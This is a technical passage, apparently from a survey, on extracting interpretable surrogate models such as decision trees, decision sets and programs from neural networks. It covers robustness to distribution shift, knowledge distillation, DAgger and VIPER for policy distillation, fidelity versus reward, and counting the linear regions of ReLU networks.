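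$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ell\big(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta)\big)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\, \ell\big(g(x+\delta), f(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

The left-hand side moves every input by the same amount, while the right-hand side moves each input by whatever amount is worst for it. The right-hand side therefore also covers modest changes in correlation and spread, which a common shift leaves unchanged. It does not cover large changes in proportions. For example, turning a population that is 10% diabetic into one that is 40% diabetic could require moving many patients much further than $\Delta$ allows.

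They wanted $\Delta$ to contain shifts in only a few features, since people often ask what happens when a few things change. Limiting the number of changed features makes the optimisation hard, so they limit the total change instead:

$$\Delta = \Big\{\delta : \sum_i |\delta_i| \le s_0,\;\; \max_i |\delta_i| \le \delta_{\max}\Big\}.$$

With $s_0 = 2$ and $\delta_{\max} = 1$, two features can move by 1 each, or 20 features by 0.1 each. The paper states that this set always includes every shift of up to $s_0$ features by at most $\delta_{\max}$, but that is true only if $\delta_{\max} \le 1$.

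For a linear surrogate, the fitter repeats three steps:

1. Take a training input and calculate how quickly the loss changes with each feature.
2. Find the shift in $\Delta$ that would raise the loss most if it kept changing at those rates. This is a linear program. Its solution moves the most influential features by $\delta_{\max}$ each until the total change reaches $s_0$.
3. Query the network at the shifted input and adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the loss there.

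The first step uses the network's derivatives, which someone who receives only class labels doesn't have.

A decision set, an unordered collection of if-then rules, can't be adjusted in small steps. To fit one, ROPE draws a fixed number of random shifts and applies them to each training input. A rule counts as wrong on an input it covers if the network assigns any shifted version of that input a different class than the rule does. A local search then looks for a limited number of rules that cover many inputs with few such errors.

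Random shifts are less likely to include the worst one when there are many features. If each shift moves two of 20 features up or down by a fixed amount, there are 760 possible shifts, and a random sample of 100 has about a 12% chance of including the worst one.

ROPE also penalises correct rules, because it checks whether a rule applies to the input before the shift. This check makes the search tractable. In the loan example, the rule "approve if both features exceed 0.5" matches the network exactly. If a shift lowers an applicant's income from 0.51 to 0.49, the network refuses the loan and ROPE counts an error against the rule, even though the rule no longer applies to the shifted applicant.

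A surrogate that does well on the upper bound is also suited to what-if questions. Suppose both models output numbers, the loss is their absolute difference, and the average worst-case loss is at most $\varepsilon$. If one feature changes by up to $\delta_{\max}$, the resulting changes in the two outputs differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. Ordinary fidelity doesn't guarantee this, as the example with two equal features shows.

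### Results on a second state, school district and county

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on three data sets, each from two places. They fitted the surrogates using only data from one place and measured fidelity on data from the other. The data covered 31,000 defendants released on bail in two states, 19,000 students in two school districts and 22,000 patients in two Californian counties. The original model was a five-layer network.

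The researchers compared ROPE with three ordinary methods, LIME, SHAP and MUSE. LIME and SHAP explain individual predictions with linear models, and the researchers combined several of these models into one surrogate. MUSE fits a two-level decision set. Some versions of ROPE divided the data into clusters and fitted a separate surrogate to each. Each table cell gives fidelity at the first location, then at the second.

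| Surrogate | Bail | Graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 61% → 59% | 57% → 57% | 70% → 68% |
| ROPE, one decision set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, logistic regression per cluster | 79% → 74% | 70% → 69% | 82% → 76% |
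| ROPE, decision set per cluster | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

With a decision set per cluster, ROPE beat the best ordinary method by 9 to 12 points after the shift. Its single surrogates are less impressive because their fidelity, though it barely fell, was low to begin with. On the bail data, LIME agreed with the network more often than they did, even after the shift.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the worst-case objective. Preparing for shifts should normally reduce fidelity on the original data somewhat, yet ROPE with a decision set per cluster was also the best method there. Using a separate decision set for each cluster probably explains part of its advantage. A fairer comparison would fit decision sets to the same clusters without the worst-case objective. The first figure in each cell also comes from the data used for fitting, so overfitting may explain some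 of the drop.

In another test, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a decision set on one state's bail data to serve as the original model, and extracted surrogates from it using the other state's data. ROPE's single decision set shared about 6.2 rules with the original, compared with 4.4 for MUSE. This is better evidence that ROPE finds the features the original uses.

They also changed the correlations, means and variances in synthetic data, and ROPE lost the least fidelity each time. But they trained those networks on random labels and plotted only the percentage drop. It is unclear how far the result applies to networks that have learned a regular pattern.

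### What distillation into neural networks found

Most experiments with extra inputs have distilled the original network into another neural network, called the student. These students aren't interpretable, but a student as large as the original has no approximation error, so any remaining disagreement must have another cause.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a lot of disagreement could remain even with extra training inputs. Adding hundreds of thousands of handwritten characters raised agreement with a small digit classifier above 99%. But for a larger network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a student with the same architecture agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 GAN-generated images added.

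When the original was an ensemble of five networks, mixup produced the highest agreement, 86%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips. Adding random noise or photographs of house numbers reduced agreement.

The students often disagreed with the original even on the images used for fitting. When those images were altered with a combination of rotations, flips and colour changes, a student of the same size as its original agreed with it on only about 60% of them. Stanton and colleagues traced the problem to training. In a smaller network, training for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the fitting data from 79% to 83%. Starting the student's weights about 40% of the way from random values to the original's final weights raised agreement to nearly 100%.

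A greedy tree learner doesn't train by gradient descent, so it won't fail in the same way, but the same check is useful. If a tree disagrees with the network on the inputs it was fitted to, a shortage of inputs isn't the main problem, and a larger tree or a better search may help more than adding inputs.

They also compared each student with one fitted to a different network. These independent students often agreed with the first network nearly as much as its own student did. Some of the agreement therefore arises because good classifiers give similar answers. Someone fitting a tree could make the same comparison with a tree fitted to a second network.

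Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, got better results by treating distillation as matching two functions. They gave the student and original networks the same altered images, used aggressive mixup and trained for up to a million passes. The students eventually reached the original's accuracy on four data sets. They reported accuracy but not fidelity.

They also fitted a student to a pet classifier using only photographs of food. It identified the breed of about 30% of pets, compared with about 3% for random guessing among 37 breeds. Images related to the original task worked much better.

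*What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (Frank and Davis, 2024) examines why some unrelated images work better than others. The table gives the accuracy of the same type of student on two tasks.

| Images used for fitting | CIFAR-10 photographs | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| Computer-generated patterns | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Food photographs | 93.2% | 60.9% |
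| Random noise | 69.2% | 3.4% |
| Aircraft photographs | 11.4% | 6.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network put most aircraft photographs into a few classes, the same problem that Pal and colleagues had with noise. Nayak and Mopuri (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, had already found that unrelated data work well when the network's predictions are balanced across classes. Anyone fitting a surrogate can check this balance by counting how often the network predicts each class.

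Frank and Davis then altered the aircraft photographs to produce pairs of images on either side of a class boundary, and other images deeper inside each class. The student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 11.4% to 88.1%. So the unaltered aircraft photographs were poor queries mainly because of where they fell relative to the boundaries. The student still needed the fewest examples when trained on the original training images, and too much alteration made the results worse.

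Later work hasn't removed the disagreement. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found agreement below 100% in every case. Students that agreed more with the original also gained more from distillation, particularly on small data sets. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 30 distillation methods under distribution shift and described the methods' reliability under such shift as underexplored.

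Results on "subliminal learning" suggest that what works for student networks may not work for trees. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a student learned to recognise over half of a set of handwritten digits by imitating only three extra outputs that weren't used for classification. According to *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student can learn this from inputs that are pure noise. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the student and its teacher must start from the same weights. A tree has no weights to share, so it can't learn this way.

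### A fixed-size tree fitted to a mixture

When a surrogate must stay small, adding shifted inputs usually reduces its agreement with the network on the original ones. Suppose a network approves a loan when income plus savings exceeds 1, and the surrogate is a decision tree with only one split. Incomes are uniform between 0 and 1 at both of the bank's branches and independent of savings. Savings are uniform between 0.4 and 0.8 at the first branch, which supplies the original inputs, and between 0.2 and 0.6 at the second, which supplies the shifted ones. A share $\lambda$ of the fitting inputs comes from the second branch.

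For an applicant with savings $x_2$, the network approves incomes above $1 - x_2$. If the tree cuts income at $c$, the two disagree on incomes between $c$ and $1 - x_2$. The probability of disagreement is therefore the average distance between those two values, and the best cut is the median of $1 - x_2$ in the mixture:

$$c = 0.4 + 0.2\lambda.$$

Disagreement is then $0.1 + 2.5(c - 0.4)^2$ at the first branch and $0.1 + 2.5(c - 0.6)^2$ at the second. The figures below are illustrative and assume unlimited queries. The last column is for a third branch that the fitter doesn't know about, where savings are between 0.6 and 1.

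| Share $\lambda$ from the second branch | Cut on income | Fidelity, first branch (original) | Fidelity, second branch (shifted) | Fidelity, third branch (unanticipated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 89.4% | 84.4% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 70% |

Raising the share of shifted inputs from zero to a quarter loses 0.6 points at the first branch and gains 4.4 at the second. The loss is small because moving a cut slightly from its best position does little harm. Going from a quarter to a half brings a smaller net gain, losing 1.9 points and gaining 3.1. The change isn't always this gradual. The one-cut tree in the original loan example switched abruptly from one feature to the other.

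The trade-off is smaller for a larger tree. When the tree has three cuts, one on savings and then one on income in each of its branches, its fidelity at the first two bank branches is 95% and 87.5% with $\lambda = 0$, and 92.5% at both with $\lambda = 0.5$.

### Choosing the share

If the bank knows what share of future applicants will come from the second branch, $\lambda$ should equal that share so that the mixture is the target distribution. If the share is unknown, the cautious choice is the $\lambda$ that gives the highest fidelity at the worse of the two branches, which is 0.5 here.

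That rule can work poorly when one group is much harder to match than the other. If no small tree can agree with the network on more than 70% of the harder group, the rule will sacrifice fidelity on the easier group for tiny gains on the harder one. It is better to compare each group's fidelity with that of a tree of the same size fitted to that group alone.

Another option is to limit the loss at the first branch. If the bank accepts a loss of one point there, $\lambda$ can rise to about 0.32, which brings the second branch to 85.3%. The fitter can try several values of $\lambda$ by reweighting the same labelled inputs, then compare the trees on fresh samples from each population. Even a small share gives some protection, since the density-ratio bound limits disagreement on the shifted population to $1/\lambda$ times disagreement on the mixture.

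### When the shift is a different one

Adding inputs to prepare the surrogate for the second branch lowered its fidelity at the third. The extra inputs moved the cut up, but the third branch's applicants have more savings and need a lower cut. The three-cut tree has the same problem, and its fidelity at the third branch falls from 87.5% to 80% as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.5.

Worst-case fitting over shifts in savings of 0.2 in either direction would cover both branches, but it would leave the single cut at 0.4 because any move that helps one branch hurts the other. Too small a set of shifts leaves the surrogate unprotected against larger ones, but a small tree fitted to too large a set may lose most of its fidelity on the original population.

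Extra inputs can also fail to expose a surrogate's mistake. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' example, the surrogate tests the wrong one of two features, and adding more rows wouldn't reveal this if the two features were still equal in all of them. The fitter has to change one feature without changing the other, and with many features there are too many such combinations to try them all.

Refitting after the shift has happened is often easier than predicting it. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested an explainer that describes the internal activations of a small ReLU network. The fixed explainer became steadily less faithful as the shift grew, as a surrogate can, while a version adapted to the shifted inputs stayed close to the network. For a tree surrogate, the bank could run the tree and the network on each month's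 applicants. If the two start to disagree more often, the bank can add those applicants to the fitting data with the labels the network has already given them.

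## Distilling a policy on the states the surrogate visits

When a network steers a car or runs an elevator, each action affects the inputs it receives next, whereas a bank's applicants are the same whichever model scores them. A surrogate that replaces the network can therefore cause its own distribution shift, because a mistake can lead it into situations the network would have avoided, where nobody has compared the two.

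A policy is a model that receives a state at each step, such as a car's position and speed, and chooses an action. Most of the networks below learned their policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The surrogate's on-policy states are those that arise while it is choosing the actions.

### An elevator controller with the network in charge

Craven also applied TREPAN to a policy, a network that Crites and Barto had trained to control the four elevator cars in a simulated ten-storey building. The network estimates one Q value for stopping a car and another for letting it continue, then picks the action with the higher value. A Q value is the long-run reward for taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards. The reward penalises the squares of passengers' waiting times.

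Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours with down traffic only and recorded 16,623 states with the network's choices. The tree he extracted has only four internal nodes, with 14 conditions between them. He then tested it on three more 30-hour runs, where it agreed with the network on 89.4% of states with down traffic only, 90.8% with traffic in both directions, and 91.9% with twice as much up traffic.

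So the tree coped well with a change in traffic that it wasn't fitted to. But because the network was in control during all three test runs, the three percentages don't cover some of the states the tree would reach if it were in control. It would sometimes pass a floor where the network would have stopped, and people there would wait longer than anyone did in the recorded data.

The disagreements may not matter much for the passengers. When Craven plotted the Q values for a sample of states, most disagreements were in states where stopping and continuing had nearly equal values. He suggested adding a third class, "either", for such states. But at about 10% disagreement, the tree would still choose differently from the network well over a thousand times in 30 hours. Craven didn't report how long passengers would wait with the tree in control.

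### How mistakes add up

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let $J(f)$ be the network's expected total cost and $J(g)$ the surrogate's. The simplest way to fit the surrogate is behaviour cloning, which uses only states from the network's own runs. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the network and the surrogate disagree on the state the network reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

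Until its first mistake, the surrogate follows the network exactly, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the surrogate may be somewhere it has no data for, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step. There are at most $T$ of those, so

$$J(g) - J(f) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, T \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

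Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$ on some problems.

They get a better bound by measuring disagreement on the surrogate's own states. Let $J_t$ be the expected cost if the surrogate acts for the first $t$ steps and the network takes over for the rest. Then $J_0$ is the network's cost, $J_T$ is the surrogate's, and the difference between them is the sum of the changes from $J_{t-1}$ to $J_t$. Each change depends only on who acts at step $t$. If both would choose the same action there, nothing changes. Otherwise the cost rises by at most $u$, defined as the largest increase in total cost from taking one wrong action and then letting the network continue. Therefore

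$$J(g) - J(f) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(J_t - J_{t-1}\right) \;\le\; uT\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the disagreement on the states the surrogate visits.

Suppose a tree imitates a network that keeps a car on a road, and each step off the road carries a penalty of 1. On states the network visits, the tree picks a wrong action 0.1% of the time, and a wrong action puts the car in a ditch. The network could get the car out within five steps, so $u = 5$. But the network never drives into the ditch, so a tree fitted to its runs has no data from there and leaves the car stuck.

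| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for a tree fitted to the network's states, $T^2\varepsilon$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected steps off the road for that tree | 4.9 | 368 |
| Bound for a tree that also agrees 99.9% of the time on its own states, $uT\varepsilon$ | 0.5 | 5 |

When the task is ten times as long, the first tree's cost is about 75 times as high. Over 1,000 steps, the tree agrees with the network on 99.9% of the states the network visits but only 63% of the states the tree itself visits.

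If there is a cliff beside the road instead of a ditch, even the network can't recover, and $u$ can be as large as $T$. The second bound is then no better than the first. Querying the network at the bottom of the cliff doesn't help, because no action there leads back to the road.

### The DAgger loop

The second bound is only useful if the fitter can find a surrogate that agrees with the network on its own states. Those states aren't known in advance, because they depend on the surrogate. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), finds them by running it:

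1. Run the network, record the states it visits and its actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Run the current surrogate and record the states it visits.
3. Query the network on each of these states and add the answers to the data.
4. Refit the surrogate to all the data collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then return the surrogate that does best in validation.

In the driving example, the first surrogate drives into the ditch in round one. The network labels those states with the actions that lead out, and the next surrogate can imitate them. The loop resembles the counterexample searches described earlier, but it needs no separate search because the surrogate reaches the states where it needs more data by making mistakes.

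Early surrogates can visit states that later ones never reach, which wastes queries. DAgger can therefore let the network choose some of the actions in early rounds. Ross and colleagues found that it often works best to let the network choose every action in the first round and none after that.

The guarantee depends on the data accumulating. As the data set grows, each new batch changes the fit less. After enough rounds, at least one surrogate must do nearly as well on its own states as the best permitted surrogate does on all the states collected. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be that best surrogate's error over $N$ rounds. Then some surrogate in the sequence satisfies

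$$J(g) \le J(f) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

The term $\varepsilon_N$ is approximation error, measured on the states that the surrogates visited, so more rounds won't remove it.

The required number of rounds is also large. With a few runs per round, it grows as $u^2T^2$, which is 25 million for the driving example before any constant factors. In practice, people use far fewer rounds and check the resulting policy by running it.

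Ross and colleagues also discuss two older methods with similar guarantees, but neither suits a surrogate that people need to read. One trains a separate policy for every time step, and the other produces a random mixture of policies. DAgger returns a single deterministic policy, so there is only one tree to read.

The main argument against DAgger concerns how much labelling it requires from the network. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) cites an analysis showing that, in general, no method can improve on behaviour cloning when labelling is measured by the number of complete runs the expert labels. The paper's own algorithm queries the expert on single states instead, and it needs significantly fewer state labels than behaviour cloning, provided the expert can recover from mistakes with little added loss. This is roughly the condition that $u$ is small.

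These results matter most when the expert is a person, whose time is expensive. A network needs no more computation to label a state the surrogate visits than one it visits itself, though running the surrogate in the real world may be costly. The theory also assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly, which a small tree usually can't do when the expert is a network.

### Giving more weight to states where mistakes are costly

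DAgger treats all disagreements alike, even when both actions are about equally good, so a small tree may use its few cuts on choices that don't matter. The two cart-pole trees described earlier, for example, had similar fidelity but very different rewards.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the network's Q values to focus on the costly mistakes. Let $V(s)$ be the total future reward if the network acts from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s, a)$ the total if action $a$ comes first and the network acts after that. The loss of surrogate $g$ in state $s$ is

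$$\ell(s, g) = V(s) - Q(s, g(s)).$$

This loss is zero if the surrogate chooses the network's action and small if it chooses one that is nearly as good. By the same step-by-step sum as before, $T$ times the average loss on the surrogate's own states is exactly the network's reward minus the surrogate's.

Standard tree learners can't minimise this loss directly, but they can work with weighted data. The algorithm, VIPER, weights each state by the most that a wrong action could cost there:

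$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a).$$

In each round, VIPER runs the current tree, queries the network and adds the results to the data, as DAgger does. It then draws a new sample from the data, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and fits an ordinary CART tree to that sample. Suppose the data contain 990 states on a straight road with a weight of 0.1 each and 10 states beside a cliff with a weight of 50 each. The cliff states are 1% of the data but about 83% of the new sample. At the end, VIPER returns the tree that does best in validation. Each tree leads to different states, so comparing them fairly requires running each one.

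With two actions, the weight equals the value lost by choosing the wrong one, but with more actions it can overstate the loss. If three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the state gets a weight of 10, although confusing the first two loses only 0.1. The tree may then use splits to separate those two actions.

For networks that don't compute Q values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each action. The weight then depends on how low a probability the network assigns to its least likely action, which may have little to do with how much reward a bad action would lose.

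VIPER's bound is $J(g) \le J(f) + T\varepsilon_N$, plus a term that hardly grows with $T$. It no longer has the factor $u$, but $\varepsilon_N$ now includes the weights, so the bound is better only if the tree is accurate on the critical states. The theorem also requires a convex loss, which tree learning doesn't have, so strictly it covers a version of the algorithm that doesn't produce trees. One of the three NIPS reviewers of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) asked how VIPER's heuristics affect the theory.

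### Tree sizes and rewards

In the Atari game Pong, the original network takes the screen as input, while the tree takes a few numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. The final score ranges from −21 to 21, and the network always scores 21. VIPER used 80 rounds of ten games each. The table shows the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
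|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The weighting makes the trees between 4 and 27 times smaller. A tree with 769 nodes still has 385 leaves, which is too many for most people to follow. The 31-node tree has 16 leaves and is readable, but it only manages a draw against an opponent that the network beats 21–0.

Cart-pole needs a much smaller tree, and one with a single cut and two leaves gets the full reward of 200, the same as the network. Fitted Q iteration, an older method that learns a tree policy without imitating a network, reached only 104.3 after 200,000 runs. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

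Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama report these trees' rewards but not how often the trees agree with the networks. The cart-pole tree uses only one of the four features, so its action must differ from the network's in many states, yet it earns a perfect reward.

### What the researchers verified

These trees were extracted mainly so that a solver could prove properties of them. On a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree got a perfect reward in testing, but the solver still found a case where it can lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it.

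This counterexample doesn't affect the original network, so the error is in the surrogate. Eighty rounds of this kind of querying can easily miss such an error because the tree rarely reaches that position. The researchers fixed it either by adding a node at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. After either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays within set limits. Each check took under five seconds.

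For cart-pole, the solver proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps from a small set of starting states, under a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its target after a small push. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They therefore extracted another tree from a classical controller and proved that this tree is stable near the target, but it is not a surrogate for the network.

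In Atari Pong, measuring how far a state must change before the tree's action changes took less than three seconds per state. For a comparable network, the network verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

These proofs are useful to someone who plans to run the tree instead of the network. They don't apply to the network, which may act differently in the states the proofs cover. Two of the NIPS reviewers also objected that proving correctness requires an exact model of the environment, which is often unavailable.

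### Distilling a policy into a program

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) uses short programs as surrogates. Its main test is TORCS, a car-racing simulator with 29 sensors. A person supplies a template for programs that switch between simple controllers, each of which reacts to the current error, its recent total and its rate of change. The algorithm, NDPS, fills in the conditions for switching and the numbers. One resulting program for acceleration uses just two sensors, engine speed and position on the track.

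NDPS records one lap driven by the network and finds several programs that imitate it. It picks the one with the highest reward and runs it for a lap. It then queries the network on every state the program encountered, adds the network's outputs to the data, and looks for a similar program whose outputs are closer to the network's. It repeats this until the reward no longer improves, regardless of how closely the program matches the network.

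| Driver | Lap on CG-Speedway-1 | Lap on Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program from NDPS | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program fitted without queries on its own laps | none finished | none finished |
| Program found without the network | 2:07 | none finished |

"None finished" means that 12 hours of searching produced no program that could complete the race. This is the strongest evidence here for querying the network on the states the surrogate visits. Without those queries, the search had no data on how a program that drifted slightly off the network's racing line could get back.

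The best program still drives quite differently from the network. Its steering varies only about a quarter as much, and its laps are 13% slower on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg.

A follow-up paper, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019), points out that distilling a finished network can produce a much worse policy, because the program may be unable to express what the network does. Its method, PROPEL, alternates between improving a combined policy, made of the program plus a neural network, and distilling that policy back into a program with a DAgger-style loop. This keeps the neural part close to something a program can represent. PROPEL also saves simulation time by keeping states from earlier rounds and querying the updated policy on them again.

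PROPEL reduces approximation error by changing the original network instead of enlarging the surrogate. That makes sense if the goal is a good program, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

### Driving on new tracks

Verma, Murali and colleagues also tested the network and the program on four tracks that neither had been trained on. The program finished on all of them, while the network crashed every time. They took this as a sign that programs transfer better to new environments.

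Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that the program succeeded because it was slow. They trained new networks with half the weight on speed in the reward. Many of these never learned to finish the training track, so the last column counts only those that did.

| New track | Original network | Program | Cautious networks that finished |
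|---|---|---|---|
| CG Track 2 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:41 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:52 | 9 of 13 |
| Alpine 2 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:17 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:20 | 4 of 4 |

Cautious driving explains much of the program's success. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if the search had found a faster program, it would also have failed on new tracks. In a parking task where the test spaces were tighter than the training spaces, programs succeeded only 16% of the time and networks only 18%.

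For someone who wants to understand the original network, the program's success on new tracks is a failure of fidelity. A person who read the program to learn how the network drives on E-Road would expect the network to finish the lap, but it crashes. Running the program on E-Road and querying the network along the way would show where their actions differ, but Verma, Murali and colleagues reported only lap times and rewards for these tracks.

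### A comparison of 40,000 surrogates

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 policies to existing networks. The policies were linear models, trees and very small networks, and the study compared fitting them with behaviour cloning, DAgger and the weighted version of DAgger that VIPER is based on.

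DAgger earned more reward than behaviour cloning on classic control tasks and simulated robots. On Atari games, where the surrogates received the positions of objects instead of pixels, the weighted version did best of the methods tested, which did not include behaviour cloning. The surrogates almost always matched the original networks on the classic tasks, but on average they fell short on the robots and Atari games.

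Some fairly simple surrogates solved Pong, which has 20 features, and half-cheetah, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, which has 180 features and 18 actions. Running the surrogate to collect states doesn't remove the difficulty of having many features, because a small model still has to choose good actions in all the states it reaches. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the number of features may not be the only reason Seaquest wasn't solved.

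Kohler and colleagues ranked the surrogates by reward, so their results don't show which method gives the highest fidelity. Weighting probably lowers fidelity in some cases, since it leaves a small tree with fewer splits for states where the choice of action matters little.

### High reward with low fidelity

A surrogate can earn almost as much reward as the network while rarely agreeing with it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama construct an example that works like a corridor, with a reward of $T$ at the left end and a reward just under $T$ at the right end. The network goes left, then takes the final step down needed to collect the reward there.

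A surrogate that always goes left differs from the network on only one step, but it misses the turn and earns no reward. It still has higher fidelity than a surrogate that always goes right, which disagrees with the network on a large, fixed share of steps but earns nearly the maximum reward.

Reward matters more if the surrogate will replace the network, but people who use the surrogate to predict or explain the network need the two to agree. For example, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to fit a tree to an agent and then explains the agent's behaviour from the tree. A tree that earned a high reward by acting differently from the agent would lead to a wrong explanation.

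*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) focuses the surrogate on the choices that most affect the expected reward, much as VIPER does. This can make the method a poor choice for an auditor, who might care about other choices. For example, a self-driving car's reward may not depend on which of two routes it takes, but the people living along them would want to know which one the network chooses.

Some recent papers measure fidelity directly. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports it for every environment and learning algorithm tested, and *ReShap* (2026) reports both fidelity and reward for three kinds of surrogate. The measured fidelity still depends on which policy chose the actions while the researchers collected the states.

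*ReShap* reports an extreme case in which one network's recorded runs in two Atari games contained only one action, so the researchers couldn't fit a logistic regression. A surrogate that always repeats that action would have 100% fidelity on those runs but would reveal nothing about what the network does in other states.

### States that no run reaches

On-policy querying works with many features because a policy visits only a small part of the state space. Splitting the range of each of the car's 29 sensors in half divides the space into about 537 million blocks, but a lap of 3,000 steps can pass through at most 3,000 of them. To drive well, the surrogate only has to agree with the network in the states it visits, and the network is queried only in those states.

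Even within one environment, the runs can miss rare situations. If a situation comes up in one in 10,000 runs, the 800 games that VIPER played for Pong have only about an 8% chance of including it. The ball near the edge in toy Pong may have been such a case. Starting some runs from unusual states would help, if the simulator allows it.

The loop also collects few states from runs with the network in control. After 80 equal rounds, these make up only the first batch, or 1.25% of the data. This hardly matters if the later surrogates drive much like the network, because they visit similar states. Otherwise, a small tree may use many of its leaves for situations that the network never gets into. For a surrogate meant to explain the network, it is safer to keep adding runs with the network in control, as in the earlier mixtures of original and shifted inputs.

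Changing the surrogate changes the states it reaches. When Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama added a node to repair the toy Pong tree, the paddle moved differently, so the states collected for the old tree no longer exactly matched those the new tree reached. They could check the repaired tree with a solver because they knew the rules of the game. If the rules aren't known, someone who edits a surrogate by hand should run it again and query the network on the new states.

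## Linear regions and the query budget

A surrogate that drives a car only has to match the network in the states it reaches. If people are to trust a surrogate anywhere in the input space, the fitter needs to estimate how many queries that takes. A ReLU network computes a single linear function in each of its linear regions, so one plan is to query the network in every region. For 100 neurons and ten inputs, this could take most of a year at a million queries a second. But the number of regions can be far higher or far lower than the number of queries a surrogate needs.

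### How neurons divide the input space

A ReLU neuron is off, with an output of zero, on one side of a boundary and on at the other. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with one input $x$ and three neurons:

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0, 1 - x), \qquad c = \max(0, 4a + 2b - 3).$$

Here $c$ is the network's output. Neuron $a$ switches once, at 0, and neuron $b$ switches once, at 1. Neuron $c$ is in the second layer, so its input is a bent line, and it switches twice, at −0.5 and 0.5. The four switching points divide the number line into five intervals.

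| Input | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.5 | $b$, $c$ | $-2x - 1$ |
| −0.5 to 0 | $b$ | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | $a$, $b$ | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | $a$, $b$, $c$ | $2x - 1$ |
| above 1 | $a$, $c$ | $4x - 3$ |

Three neurons in a single layer could make at most four intervals, because each would switch only once.

The boundary of a first-layer neuron is a straight line when the network has two inputs, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line, when it has more. The boundary of a later neuron can bend wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. In another example from Serra and colleagues, a network has two inputs and three layers of two neurons each. The first layer makes four regions, and the other two layers cut these into 20.

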